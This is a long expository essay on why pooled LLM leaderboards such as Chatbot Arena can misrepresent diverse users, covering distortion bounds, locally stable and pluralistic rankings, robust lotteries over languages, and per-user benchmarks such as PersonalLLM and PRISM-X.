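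That ratio makes the loss look larger than it is. The average values are about 0.025 and 0.010, a difference of about 0.015, because almost nobody in this population gets much from any model. The travellers' ratio is smaller, at 1.65, but they lose 0.26 on the same scale. A large distortion bound shows that a method can't guarantee a good result, but it is a poor estimate of how much users are missing.

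Collecting more information from each person can overcome the limit. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that a suitable method can recover the ranking by average value if the same user compares the same two models several times on the same task. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two models. Their proof treats each repeat as an independent vote, which is optimistic because people may remember their earlier choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead adds the time each person took to choose, and finds that under its model of behaviour this reduces the distortion to 1, which means no loss.

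Collecting more votes per user isn't enough if the ranking method stays the same. Gölz and colleagues showed that their limit applies to Bradley–Terry rankings, and to many other methods, even when each user makes several comparisons.

### Whether real leaderboards are affected

Each of these theorems shows that a pooled score can mislead for at least one constructed population, but not that the users of any given leaderboard form such a population. Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds to Chatbot Arena and conclude that its top model may be about β times less useful than another model on the list. This is a worst case derived from the formula. They did not estimate β or users' values from Arena's votes.

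They also warn that the gap could be unlimited under some ways of choosing which models to compare, and that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. This concern seems weaker, because the weighting that Chiang and colleagues describe should largely correct the imbalance.

Haghtalab and colleagues used LMArena data to test whether its ranking represents large groups of users. However, they had to simulate the users, grouping them around the separate rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. They therefore assumed that preferences differ between users in the way that rankings differ between tasks, so their test cannot establish that real users are split.

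Ratings on a scale allow a more direct check. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees, and held out other ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. When a method made the same choice for everyone, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78% of the value that the best fixed choice for that group would have given. Choices tailored to each group raised this to about 93%. The loss from pooling was real, but far smaller than the tenfold losses that the theory allows.

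## The case for rankings that represent every large group

A shared public leaderboard doesn't have to rank models by the average user's preferences. Some researchers would choose the top models so that every large group likes at least one of them, even if the groups disagree about which is best.

The idea comes from the theory of electing councils and parliaments. In *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017) imagine 1,000 voters choosing ten representatives from twenty candidates. Of these voters, 501 rank the candidates from 1 to 20, and the other 499 rank them in the opposite order. If every winner has to beat every loser by a majority, candidates 1 to 10 take all the seats, and 499 voters get the ten candidates they like least. Aziz and colleagues think this can be fine for drawing up a shortlist, such as one for a prize, but not for filling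 a parliament. People use leaderboards for both purposes. A company choosing one default model wants something like a shortlist, while someone looking for a few models to try would do better with something like a parliament.

### Local stability

Aziz and colleagues proposed a condition called local stability, which Haghtalab and colleagues apply to leaderboards. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A list of five can include one model for each fifth of users, so local stability requires it to include any model that is the favorite of more than a fifth.

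In the split population, 40% of users rank the six models from *f* to *a*, so they prefer *f* to every model in the Bradley–Terry top three of *a*, *b* and *c*. The limit for a list of three is 33%, so this list is not stable. The top four and top five are also unstable, because they still omit *f* and their limits are lower, at 25% and 20%. Replacing *c* with *f* makes the top three stable. In the mixed population, the original top three is already stable.

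Requiring a ranking to represent every large group doesn't require anyone to name the groups in advance. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, give this as a reason for using such a condition, since the people running a vote often don't know beforehand which groups will matter. A group here is any set of users who all prefer the same omitted model to the ones included, whatever else they have in common.

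The condition is weak in two ways. It puts no restriction on first place, because the limit for a list of one is 100%. It also accepts *a* and *b* as the top two in the split population, because 40% is below the 50% limit for a list of two. Aziz and colleagues also consider a stricter limit of 1/(*k* + 1), which would reject that pair and stop a model from coming first if a majority preferred another model to it.

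The other weakness is that unhappy users count only if enough of them share a favourite. If the dissatisfied 40% were split among ten favourites, with 4% behind each, a top ten could leave out all ten and still pass.

A stable list does not always exist. In one version of a construction by Aziz and colleagues, 26 voters fill 7 places from 11 candidates. Eight voters care mainly about *a* and *b*, with four preferring each. The other 18 form three groups of six, each with its own trio of candidates. In each group, two voters rank their trio *x*, *y*, *z*; two rank it *y*, *z*, *x*; and two rank it *z*, *x*, *y*, so the group's preferences form a cycle. If a list includes only one of a trio, four voters in that group prefer the same missing candidate. They are enough to make the list unstable, because four is more than a seventh of 26. The list therefore needs two candidates from every trio,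 which leaves one place for *a* or *b*. The four voters who prefer the one left out are again enough to make the list unstable.

### The pluralistic leaderboard algorithm

Perfect stability can be impossible, so Haghtalab and colleagues aim for a list on which the share of users who agree on a missing model is at most a fixed multiple of 1/*k*. Their algorithm adapts a method by Jiang and colleagues, who assumed that every voter supplies a complete ranking. The adapted version needs only a limited number of pairwise comparisons from each user.

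The case for these rankings relies on the stable lottery, which *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) introduced. A stable lottery is a set of probabilities for drawing a list of models of a given length. For any rival model, the share of users who prefer it to every model on the drawn list is, on average, less than 1 divided by the list's length. A stable lottery always exists when every user ranks all the models, even if no single list is stable.

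To choose *k* models, the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Take half of the *k* places and find an approximately stable lottery over lists of that length, by asking a sample of users to compare models.
2. Count a user as satisfied with a list if their favourite model on it is at least as good as their favourite on a quarter or more of the lists that the lottery might draw. Keep the list that leaves the fewest sampled users unsatisfied.
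3. Add that list to the final selection and set the satisfied users aside.
4. Repeat the process for the remaining users with half as many places as before, until the places run out.

Apart from sampling error, each round leaves at most a quarter of its users unsatisfied, because a randomly drawn list has at most a 25% chance of falling in any given user's bottom quarter. The average list therefore leaves at most a quarter of users unsatisfied, and the best list does at least as well.

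The guarantee follows from adding up the rounds. Users who count as satisfied in the first round may still prefer an outside model, but those who prefer the same one make up at most 8/*k* of all users. The next round has half as many places, which doubles that limit, and a quarter as many users, which divides it by four, so it adds at most 4/*k*. The following rounds add at most 2/*k*, 1/*k* and so on, and the total stays below 16/*k*. Sampling error raises the factor from 16 to about 19 if the tolerance for error is 0.01, and to about 39 if it is 0.05.

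A leaderboard needs a ranking that works at every cut-off, so Haghtalab and colleagues run the algorithm for lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models, and rank each list's new models below those from earlier lists. This multiplies the guarantee by another factor of four, to about 64/*k*.

These numbers are too large to be of much use on a real leaderboard. A share of users can't exceed 100%, so a limit of 16/*k* rules out nothing unless the list is longer than 16, and a limit of 64/*k* rules out nothing unless it is longer than 64. The limits are useful mainly for showing that performance relative to the ideal can't keep getting worse as lists grow longer.

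Better limits exist if every voter supplies a complete ranking. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, describe how the best known factor fell from 16 to 9.82 and then to 4.91. They also explain a proof by Song, Nguyen and Lin that gives tighter limits for short lists. It gives each candidate a probability, chosen so that any rival ranks high, compared with a random draw, for at most a share 1 − *t* of voters. It then draws *k* candidates. The chance that all of them fall low for a given voter is at most *t*^*k*. A voter can prefer the rival to the whole list only if the rival ranks high or every draw fell low, so some list keeps the share of such voters to

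1 − *t* + *t*^*k*.

With five candidates and the best choice of *t*, this is 46.5%. So there is always a list of five for which no majority prefers an outside candidate to everyone on the list.

| Length of list | Limit for local stability | Proven possible with complete rankings | Guarantee from the 2026 algorithm, before sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 46.5% | None |
| 10 | 10% | About 30% | None |
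| 20 | 5% | About 19% | 80% |
| 100 | 1% | About 5% | 16% |

Jiang and colleagues found elections in which every list misses the stability limit by a factor of almost two, so no method can guarantee much better than 2/*k*, however much information about voters it uses.

### The test on simulated Arena users

The guarantees describe the worst possible population, and the algorithm may do much better on an ordinary one. Haghtalab and colleagues tested this on the simulated public they built from LMArena's 2025 data. They took the 20 models with the highest overall scores and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They assigned each simulated user to one category, with more users in larger categories, and made each user's ranking a random variation on their category's ranking.

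The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of model pairs it orders differently from the category's ranking. When φ is 0.1, each reversed pair makes a ranking ten times less likely, so users' rankings stay close to their category's, while at 0.9 they vary widely.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed local stability at list lengths of 4 and 5 when φ was 0.1, and at 5 when φ was 0.5. It passed at every length when φ was 0.9, because users with widely scattered preferences seldom form a large group that agrees on a missing model. The new rankings were stable at every length and setting, so the algorithm did far better here than guaranteed.

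The category rankings explain why the pooled ranking failed for lists of four and five. Two categories, which together have 30% of users, ranked a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The pooled ranking put it sixth, so lists of five or fewer leave it out. Leaving out the first choice of 30% of users is within the limit for a list of three, but over the limit for lists of four and five. A list of six includes the preview.

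This failure was mild. In the larger of the two categories, the second choice was the later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first on the pooled leaderboard. In the smaller category, it was a version of ChatGPT-4o, which ranked second. So when φ is 0.1, most of these users would have found their second-favourite of the 20 models in the top two places. The 40% in the split population are much worse served. Local stability treats both cases as violations because it depends on how many people would prefer something else, not on how much they would gain from it.

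### Collecting the comparisons

The algorithm requires more comparisons per user than Chatbot Arena, whose early voters averaged fewer than three votes. In theory, the number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to *k*. In one run of the Arena simulation, the method with the guarantee used 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee, did slightly better on stability. It used 74,150 users, who made a median of 5 comparisons and a maximum of 45.

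The busiest simulated users also answered more than 62 questions, and 62 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank all 20 models. The savings should matter more on longer leaderboards, where a complete ranking takes hundreds of comparisons.

A bigger practical obstacle is that the algorithm has to choose the pairs adaptively, using the same person's earlier answers and what it has learned from other people. Arena chooses pairs without regard to who is voting, so the algorithm can't run on the millions of votes Arena already has. Haghtalab and colleagues leave a version for existing data to future work. A website could collect the right comparisons by recruiting people for longer sessions, but paid participants might want different things from people who arrive with their own questions.

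Their proof also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of the models and always votes according to it. Real users may prefer one model for recipes and another for tax questions. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating each combination of person and task as a separate type of user, so that the proof still holds. But the algorithm then needs dozens of comparisons on the same kind of task.

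### Maximal and robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues give each model a probability instead of a rank. They start from maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the models so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any fixed opponent. The winners are the models that can receive a positive probability.

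Their example has three models and two invented groups of users, who write in English and Spanish:

| Comparison | First model's win rate in English | First model's win rate in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

Among English users, model 1 beats both other models, so the maximal lottery picks it with a probability of 100%. Among Spanish users, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1; the lottery picks each with a probability of one third. Against model 1, for example, the Spanish lottery's win rate is 50% when it picks model 1 itself, 20% when it picks model 2 and 80% when it picks model 3, an average of exactly 50%.

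Pooling the two groups makes the result unstable. If 51% of the votes are English, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall, and the lottery gives it all of the probability. If 49% are English, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery gives each of them about 49.5% and model 2 the remaining 1%. A two-point change in the share of English votes therefore moves about half of the probability from model 1 to model 3. With an English majority, model 1 is the only winner even though it loses 80% of its comparisons with model 3 among Spanish users.

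A robust lottery is meant to prevent this. Its probabilities maximize the worst win rate over every opponent and every mix of groups that the analyst thinks plausible. If the analyst thinks every mix is plausible, the lottery in this example gives model 1 a probability of two thirds and model 2 a probability of one third. Its worst win rate is then 40%, compared with 20% for model 1 alone. The worst win rate can never be above 50%, because the opponent might be an identical lottery.

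Model 2 is a surprising winner, because 80% of each group prefer model 1 to it. It gets a place because Spanish users prefer it to model 3, which they prefer to model 1. Model 3 still gets no place. A set chosen to limit losses on a random draw may therefore leave out a group's favourite.

Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to LMArena votes on 23 models, grouping the votes by the language of the prompt. There were 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. The maximal lottery on the pooled votes had one winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

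They also tested the lotteries on the fifth of the votes they had held back. As they allowed for larger changes in the mix of languages, the win rate rose in the worst-served languages and fell modestly in the best-served ones. The gap in overall win rate between the original and held-back votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2. This is decent evidence that the added models help with new votes and are not just fitted to chance patterns in the old ones.

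### Who chooses the groups

Local stability protects any group that is large enough, but a robust lottery protects only the groups that an analyst has defined. Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena's voters by prompt language because the data has no other information about them. Someone who combined Polish and Russian, or divided English by country, could get a different set of winners from the same votes. Khalaf and colleagues also used HUMAINE, a study that records people's ethnic group and politics.

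The analyst also decides how much a small group counts by setting ρ, which controls how much weight can move between groups. At 0 the method is the ordinary maximal lottery on the pooled votes. At 1 it protects each group as if that group were the whole public, so Chinese prompts, with 7% of the votes, matter as much as English ones, with 71%. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for choosing ρ to allow for sampling error in the sizes of the groups. For about 37,000 votes in four languages, at 95% confidence, the formula gives roughly 0.025. Raising ρ from there to 1 is a decision about fairness that can't be made on statistical grounds.

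Prompt language is also a doubtful measure of taste. A model that makes grammatical mistakes in Polish will lose votes on Polish prompts, even if Polish and English speakers want the same things. In that case only the model's ability varies, so a separate Polish leaderboard would deal with the problem. Grouping by language also combines people who write in the same language but have different tastes.

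Some of the reported disagreements between languages rest on very few votes. The pair with the most disagreement was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, which English users ranked in the opposite order from Chinese, Russian and Polish users. The Chinese preference came from 5 votes, the Russian from 10 and the Polish from 17. If all four groups were evenly divided on every pair of models, English users would still disagree with the other three groups by chance on about one pair in eight, ignoring ties, or about 32 of the 253 possible pairs.

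In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) use the same release of Arena data to make the much stronger claim that most users fall into one of five "preference clusters". They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, one to all the votes and the others to subsets by language, language family, task or a combination of these. They then looked for a small set of rankings that covered the votes, counting a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the model that won it a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking at the same threshold.

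The coverage figures don't support that conclusion, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings agrees with it. Any ranking without ties and its exact reverse would together match every decisive vote, even if people had voted at random. Moondra and colleagues also scored the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, and some subsets had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. As they acknowledge, the data doesn't identify voters, so they can't distinguish disagreement between users from inconsistency within one user.

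The evidence on language is somewhat better. Scores were much further apart in rankings for a single language than in rankings for random groups of votes. This suggests that language matters, whether because people's tastes differ by language or because the models' abilities do.

### Using several winners

A set of winners is easy to use if people can choose from it themselves. An app could offer the four models from the robust lottery as a menu, or a company could test all four on its own work. The lottery's probabilities would then no longer matter. A stable list is probably a better basis for the menu than the lottery, since local stability concerns what people would pick from a list. In the English and Spanish example, model 2 would be a poor choice to offer alongside model 1.

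Taken literally, a lottery means drawing a model at random for each request. The guarantee on the worst win rate applies to this use. A buyer can also set a limit on average cost, and Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best robust lottery within it. Such a limit matters because Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models read), twelve times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But users would get different models at different times for no reason they could see. A company that can recognise the language of a prompt would normally do better to choose a model for each language than to draw one at random.

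Randomness can also spread the losses among users more fairly. In *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, Song and Nguyen (2026) study lotteries over whole lists, where each list protects only some of the voters. They prove that some lottery always gives every voter at least a 63% chance of being protected. For any candidate missing from the chosen list, the protected voters who agree on that candidate make up at most 2/*k* of all voters. Raising the chance to 95% loosens this limit to 4/*k*. One fixed list could protect 63% of voters under the tighter limit, but it might leave out the same 37% every time. A leaderboard that used a lottery would show visitors different top tens, so they would lose the common reference point that a shared ranking is supposed to provide.

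These methods offer little help to a company that must ship one model to everyone. Local stability allows any model to come first, and a robust lottery usually gives several models a chance of being chosen when groups disagree. For an individual user such as the historian, a stable top five may well include a suitable model, but the leaderboard doesn't show which one.

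## The case for scoring models one user at a time

Some researchers would drop the shared ranking and score how well a model serves each person separately. The same model would get one score for the historian and another for the food lover, and it would do well with both only if it learned to answer them differently. PersonalLLM, the benchmark with the Italy example, is the clearest statement of this view. Zollo and colleagues at Columbia University first released it in September 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

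### The best answer for this user

A pooled benchmark favours the answer with the best average across everyone, while a per-user benchmark favours the answer that is best for the person who asked. If R_u(*x*, *y*) is the value that user *u* gets from answer *y* to prompt *x*, the targets are:

Pooled: choose one *y* that maximizes the average of R_u(*x*, *y*) over all users

Per user: for each user *u*, choose the *y* that maximizes R_u(*x*, *y*)

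*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines personalized alignment by the target for each user, averaged over the prompts that user might send.

If a system knew what everyone valued, tailoring its answers to each user could never lower the average score, because it could still give everyone the pooled answer. (Whether people should always get what they like is a separate question.) In practice, the system has to infer each person's values from a few choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes only people who made at least five comparisons. Even so, the median user had 7 usable comparisons in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries.

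A per-user benchmark mostly tests how well a system can answer someone who has given it very little feedback. Film recommendation services have the same problem, but they choose from a fixed catalogue, whereas a chatbot can write any answer.

### Prompts with eight good answers

Zollo and colleagues gathered 37,919 prompts from existing alignment datasets. They dropped those longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models can't process very long inputs, and randomly sampled 10,402 of the rest.

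| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, base set | 4,797 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, online set | 3,320 |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer | 1,290 |
| RewardBench | 995 |

They then collected new answers from eight of the strongest models of the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Command R+, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. They set aside 1,000 prompts for testing and 9,402 for developing methods.

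PersonalLLM's eight answers should have no obvious differences in helpfulness, length or safety, unlike the lopsided pairs in RewardBench. Any remaining differences are therefore more likely to be a matter of taste.

Some prompts don't suit this aim. The prompt in PersonalLLM's sample record asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and all eight answers are short lists. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both list bat, hat, mat, rat and sat, in that order. Strong models often write similar answers, and this may be an extreme case. But PersonalLLM's simulated users still have a favourite and a least favourite among the eight lists, so some of their "preferences" must be about punctuation or an introductory phrase.

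### Users made from reward models

A benchmark for personalization needs many users who have all judged the same answers. Zollo and colleagues consider human judgments the gold standard, but think collecting them every time a developer tries a new idea is impractical. They therefore use simulated users, each a scoring rule that represents one person's preferences.

Each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten publicly available reward models that did well on RewardBench. The value of an answer to user *i* is

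R_i(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ × RM₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂ × RM₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*₁₀ × RM₁₀(*x*, *y*)

where RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores and the weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ belong to that user and add up to 1. The dataset already contains all ten scores for every answer. Anyone can therefore create a new user by choosing ten weights, and work out that user's opinion of all 83,216 answers with simple arithmetic.

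A small example with two reward models and three answers shows how mixtures come to disagree:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| User with weights of 90% and 10% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| User with weights of 10% and 90% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Average of the two users | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The 0.83 for answer A, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2. One user picks A, the other picks C, and the average user picks B. B is a sensible choice if both users must get the same answer, but giving each user their favourite raises the average value from 0.60 to 0.83.

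The example puts both reward models on the same scale. In practice, some reward models spread their scores more widely than others. Without rescaling, a model with a wide spread can dominate a mixture even with a modest weight.

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate proportions that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how even the weights are. If α is very small, a single reward model usually gets almost all the weight. If α is very large, every reward model gets about 10% and the users become nearly identical.

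The sum of a user's squared weights is a handy measure of concentration. It is 1 when one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 when ten share it equally. With ten reward models, its expected value is

(α + 1) / (10α + 1).

This gives 0.92 when α is 0.01 and 0.55 when α is 0.1. Zollo and colleagues used an α of 0.05, which gives 1.05 / 1.5, or 0.70. A user's largest weight can't be smaller than the sum of the squared weights, so the leading reward model has, on average, at least 70% of the weight. A typical simulated user is therefore close to a single reward model, and a thousand of them are more like variations on ten types of person than a thousand separate tastes. There may be fewer than ten distinct types, since three of the reward models come from one project, OpenAssistant, and another three from a single account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

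### Comparison with persona prompting

A more common way to simulate users is persona prompting, which asks a model to judge answers as a described person would, such as someone of a given age or occupation. Zollo and colleagues consider this reductive and possibly discriminatory. They also tested whether it produces enough disagreement to be useful. They had one of their ten reward models score the test answers for 1,000 personas, drawn at random from PersonaHub, a large collection, and compared the results with those of 1,000 mixtures.

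| Share of test prompts on which … | Mixtures | Persona prompting |
|---|---|---|
| one answer is the favourite of most users | About 50% | About 90% |
| at least five answers are somebody's favourite | About 60% | About 30% |

The personas also strongly favoured four of the eight answer models, while the mixtures spread their choices more evenly.

The mixtures clearly disagree more, but these measures don't show that they disagree the way people do. A thousand users who chose at random would beat both methods, because on almost every prompt no answer would get a majority and all eight answers would be somebody's favourite. The comparison also put persona prompting at somewhat of a disadvantage, because developers train reward models to score answers, not to imagine being someone else. A chat model might have responded more to the descriptions.

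The mixtures' choices differed in plausible places, which is more encouraging. They varied more on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". Zollo and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each user's most and least preferred answers. The users tended to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, though to different degrees, and no shared taste for length or bullet points explained their choices.

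### The OpinionQA check

Zollo and colleagues compared the simulated users with people on OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions that members of the US public had already answered. One question asks how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions, with four options from "very worried" to "not at all worried".

The score for each question is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real shares of people choosing each answer. This distance depends on how many people would have to change their answer to make the shares match, and by how many steps. Moving everyone from one end of the scale to the other gives a distance of 1. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US public as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also came closer than those models to 59 of 60 demographic groups.

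These scores are less impressive than they look, because it seems possible to do well on this test without knowing much about people. If real respondents split 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% across the four options, simulated users who answered at random, with 25% choosing each option, would score 0.90. Compared with US citizens' answers, OpenAI's ada, a small model from 2020, scored 0.823, close to the simulated users' 0.836, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.700.

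Matching overall shares can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates gets the overall share right, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. PersonalLLM's users don't belong to demographic groups. Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with all sixty demographic groups, so the 59 favourable results are much closer to one independent result than to 59.

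Simulated users could perfectly match the share of real people who choose each survey answer, even if every simulated user held a combination of opinions that no real person holds. Choosing an option in a survey is also quite different from choosing between several paragraphs of advice. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, make a similar objection to surveys such as OpinionQA, because people don't normally use language models by answering multiple-choice questions.

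### Learning from a few choices

Zollo and colleagues used the benchmark to test whether a chatbot, Llama 3 8B, could adapt to new users. They simulated 1,000 users, with one test prompt each. They gave the chatbot some examples of earlier choices, had it write a new answer, and scored that answer with the user's own mixture. They also counted how often the new answer beat GPT-4o's.

In one experiment, the chatbot could learn from the user's history on five similar prompts, which included the user's most and least preferred of the eight answers to each. The chatbot received one, three or five of these prompts, with the most preferred answer, the least preferred answer or both.

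Showing Llama 3 8B only the liked answers worked best, but disliked answers that Zollo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled as liked were also better than no examples. They suggest this is because all eight models that wrote the answers were stronger than Llama 3 8B, so it could improve by imitating even a user's least favourite answer. Much of the gain may therefore have come from copying better writing rather than learning anyone's taste. Llama 3 8B did seem to learn something about taste, since disliked answers helped more when they were labelled correctly. A cleaner test would have shown it answers liked by a randomly chosen different user.

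The other experiment dealt with the "cold start" problem, in which a new user's history has nothing to do with the current question. Each new user had judged five random prompts. There was also a database of 10,000 earlier users, each with 50 judged prompts. The method works like this:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Describe each user by the average difference between the embeddings of their liked and disliked answers.
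2. Find the 20 earlier users whose descriptions are most similar to the new user's.
3. Among the prompts that those 20 users judged, find the three most similar to the new prompt, and show the chatbot the answers they liked.

This worked only slightly better than using the new user's own unrelated history. Describing users by only their liked or only their disliked answers was less effective. That suggests that finding similar users mattered, not just finding relevant prompts.

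The small gain is a little discouraging, because real people would be harder to match. On average, a tenth of the earlier users have the same leading reward model as any given user, so the database contains many users with very similar preferences. Each example also compares the best and worst of eight answers, which is more informative than an ordinary vote between two.

Dong and colleagues later tried other methods on PersonalLLM's data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using one pooled reward model for everyone. Group preference optimization, which trains on many existing users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, did much better. With between 30 and 300 comparisons from a new user, it came close to a reward model trained on that user's full data of about 100,000 comparisons. But even 30 comparisons is more than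 the median user had in either of the real datasets.

### Whether reward models can stand in for people

Zollo and colleagues present PersonalLLM as a simulation for developing methods, and don't claim that its simulated users closely resemble people. They compare it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to improve image recognition. Few people need a computer to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, but Zollo and colleagues argue that the task was hard enough for progress on it to carry over to real applications. Researchers also routinely test recommendation methods on simulated users. Dong and colleagues accept that a simulation can help researchers improve their methods without perfectly copying human preferences.

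A method that succeeds on PersonalLLM has learned to predict mixtures of reward models, but whether it has also learned anything about people is an open question. This limits the analogy with ImageNet, whose photographs show real dogs, so that success there does require learning something about dogs.

One reason for doubt is that developers usually train reward models to predict what people in general prefer, so the ten models may be ten imperfect measurements of the same thing. Small errors rarely change which answer scores higher when one is much better, but they can when the answers are close in quality. The models could therefore agree about RewardBench's lopsided pairs and disagree about eight good answers without reflecting different preferences. The extra disagreement on poems and opinions counts somewhat against this explanation, because measurement error should cause at least as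 much disagreement on factual prompts, where good answers tend to be most alike.

Dong and colleagues compared disagreement in PersonalLLM with disagreement among people. They treated eight of its reward models as users and took the human judgments from a dataset in which five people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| | PersonalLLM, eight reward models | Reddit summaries, five people |
|---|---|---|
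| Pairs with any disagreement | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority | 16% | 27% |
| How often each user sided with the majority | 33% to 93% | 81% to 87% |

The reward models disagreed with each other on more pairs than the five people did, partly because there were more models, but they split closely on fewer. One reward model dissented from the majority on about 67% of all pairs, or roughly three-quarters of the pairs with any disagreement, which was far more often than any of the five people did.

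This difference affects how useful personalization appears to be. The best methods for learning individual preferences clearly beat a single pooled reward model on PersonalLLM, but nearly all the methods, including the pooled model, did about equally well on the Reddit summaries. Summarizing is a narrow task, though, and five raters are too few to represent the public.

Simulated users also give an answer the same score every time. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are nearly this consistent. Zollo and colleagues got consistent scores by having their reward models process one answer at a time, since many reward models can score the same answer differently depending on how many answers they process at once.

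Another objection, which Zollo and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody checked the answers by hand. If Mixtral made a factual mistake that GPT-4o avoided, a simulated user who preferred Mixtral's answer would appear to have unusual taste, and a personalization method could score higher by making similar mistakes. Using strong models makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. Each answer was also limited to 512 tokens, so some may stop partway through. A later benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), used human evaluators to confirm that both answers in a pair were good and differed mainly in how well they suited the user.

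Researchers still use PersonalLLM roughly as its creators intended. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tests a method by having it adapt to unseen reward models as if they were new users. *PAFO* (2026) uses the dataset to simulate 100 users with 20 preference pairs each. This seems a reasonable way to compare methods cheaply, as long as nobody treats the winning margin as a forecast of how much real users would benefit. Claims for other benchmarks are similarly limited. For example, *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) describes its synthetic users as a controlled diagnostic rather than a complete simulation of real behaviour.

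### Tests against real people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested persona prompting directly. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbots for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one condition GPT-4o ranked the chatbots after reading the person's real conversations, and in another it held its own conversations first.

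| Method | How often it identified the person's favourite of four |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% |

The overall results looked far better. The four chatbots' total scores from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their scores from the human rankings. A correlation between four pairs of numbers isn't strong evidence, and in one condition the simulation put the top two chatbots in the wrong order, but it got the broad pattern right.

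Position bias helps explain how the simulation could do well overall and badly on individuals. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it chose the chatbot listed first as its favourite 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2%. People chose the first 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for every trial, so the bias largely cancelled out in the totals but still made many individual predictions wrong. A simulation can therefore reproduce a leaderboard without capturing much about any particular user's preferences, which is a serious problem if it is meant to test personalization. PersonalLLM at least avoids this bias, because its reward models score each answer separately.

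The experiment also tested personalization by showing participants one answer from each of four chatbots. They preferred the chatbot trained on their own PRISM ratings 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the one whose instructions included a description of the user 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, the personally trained chatbot scored only about 1.5 points higher than the one trained on pooled ratings.

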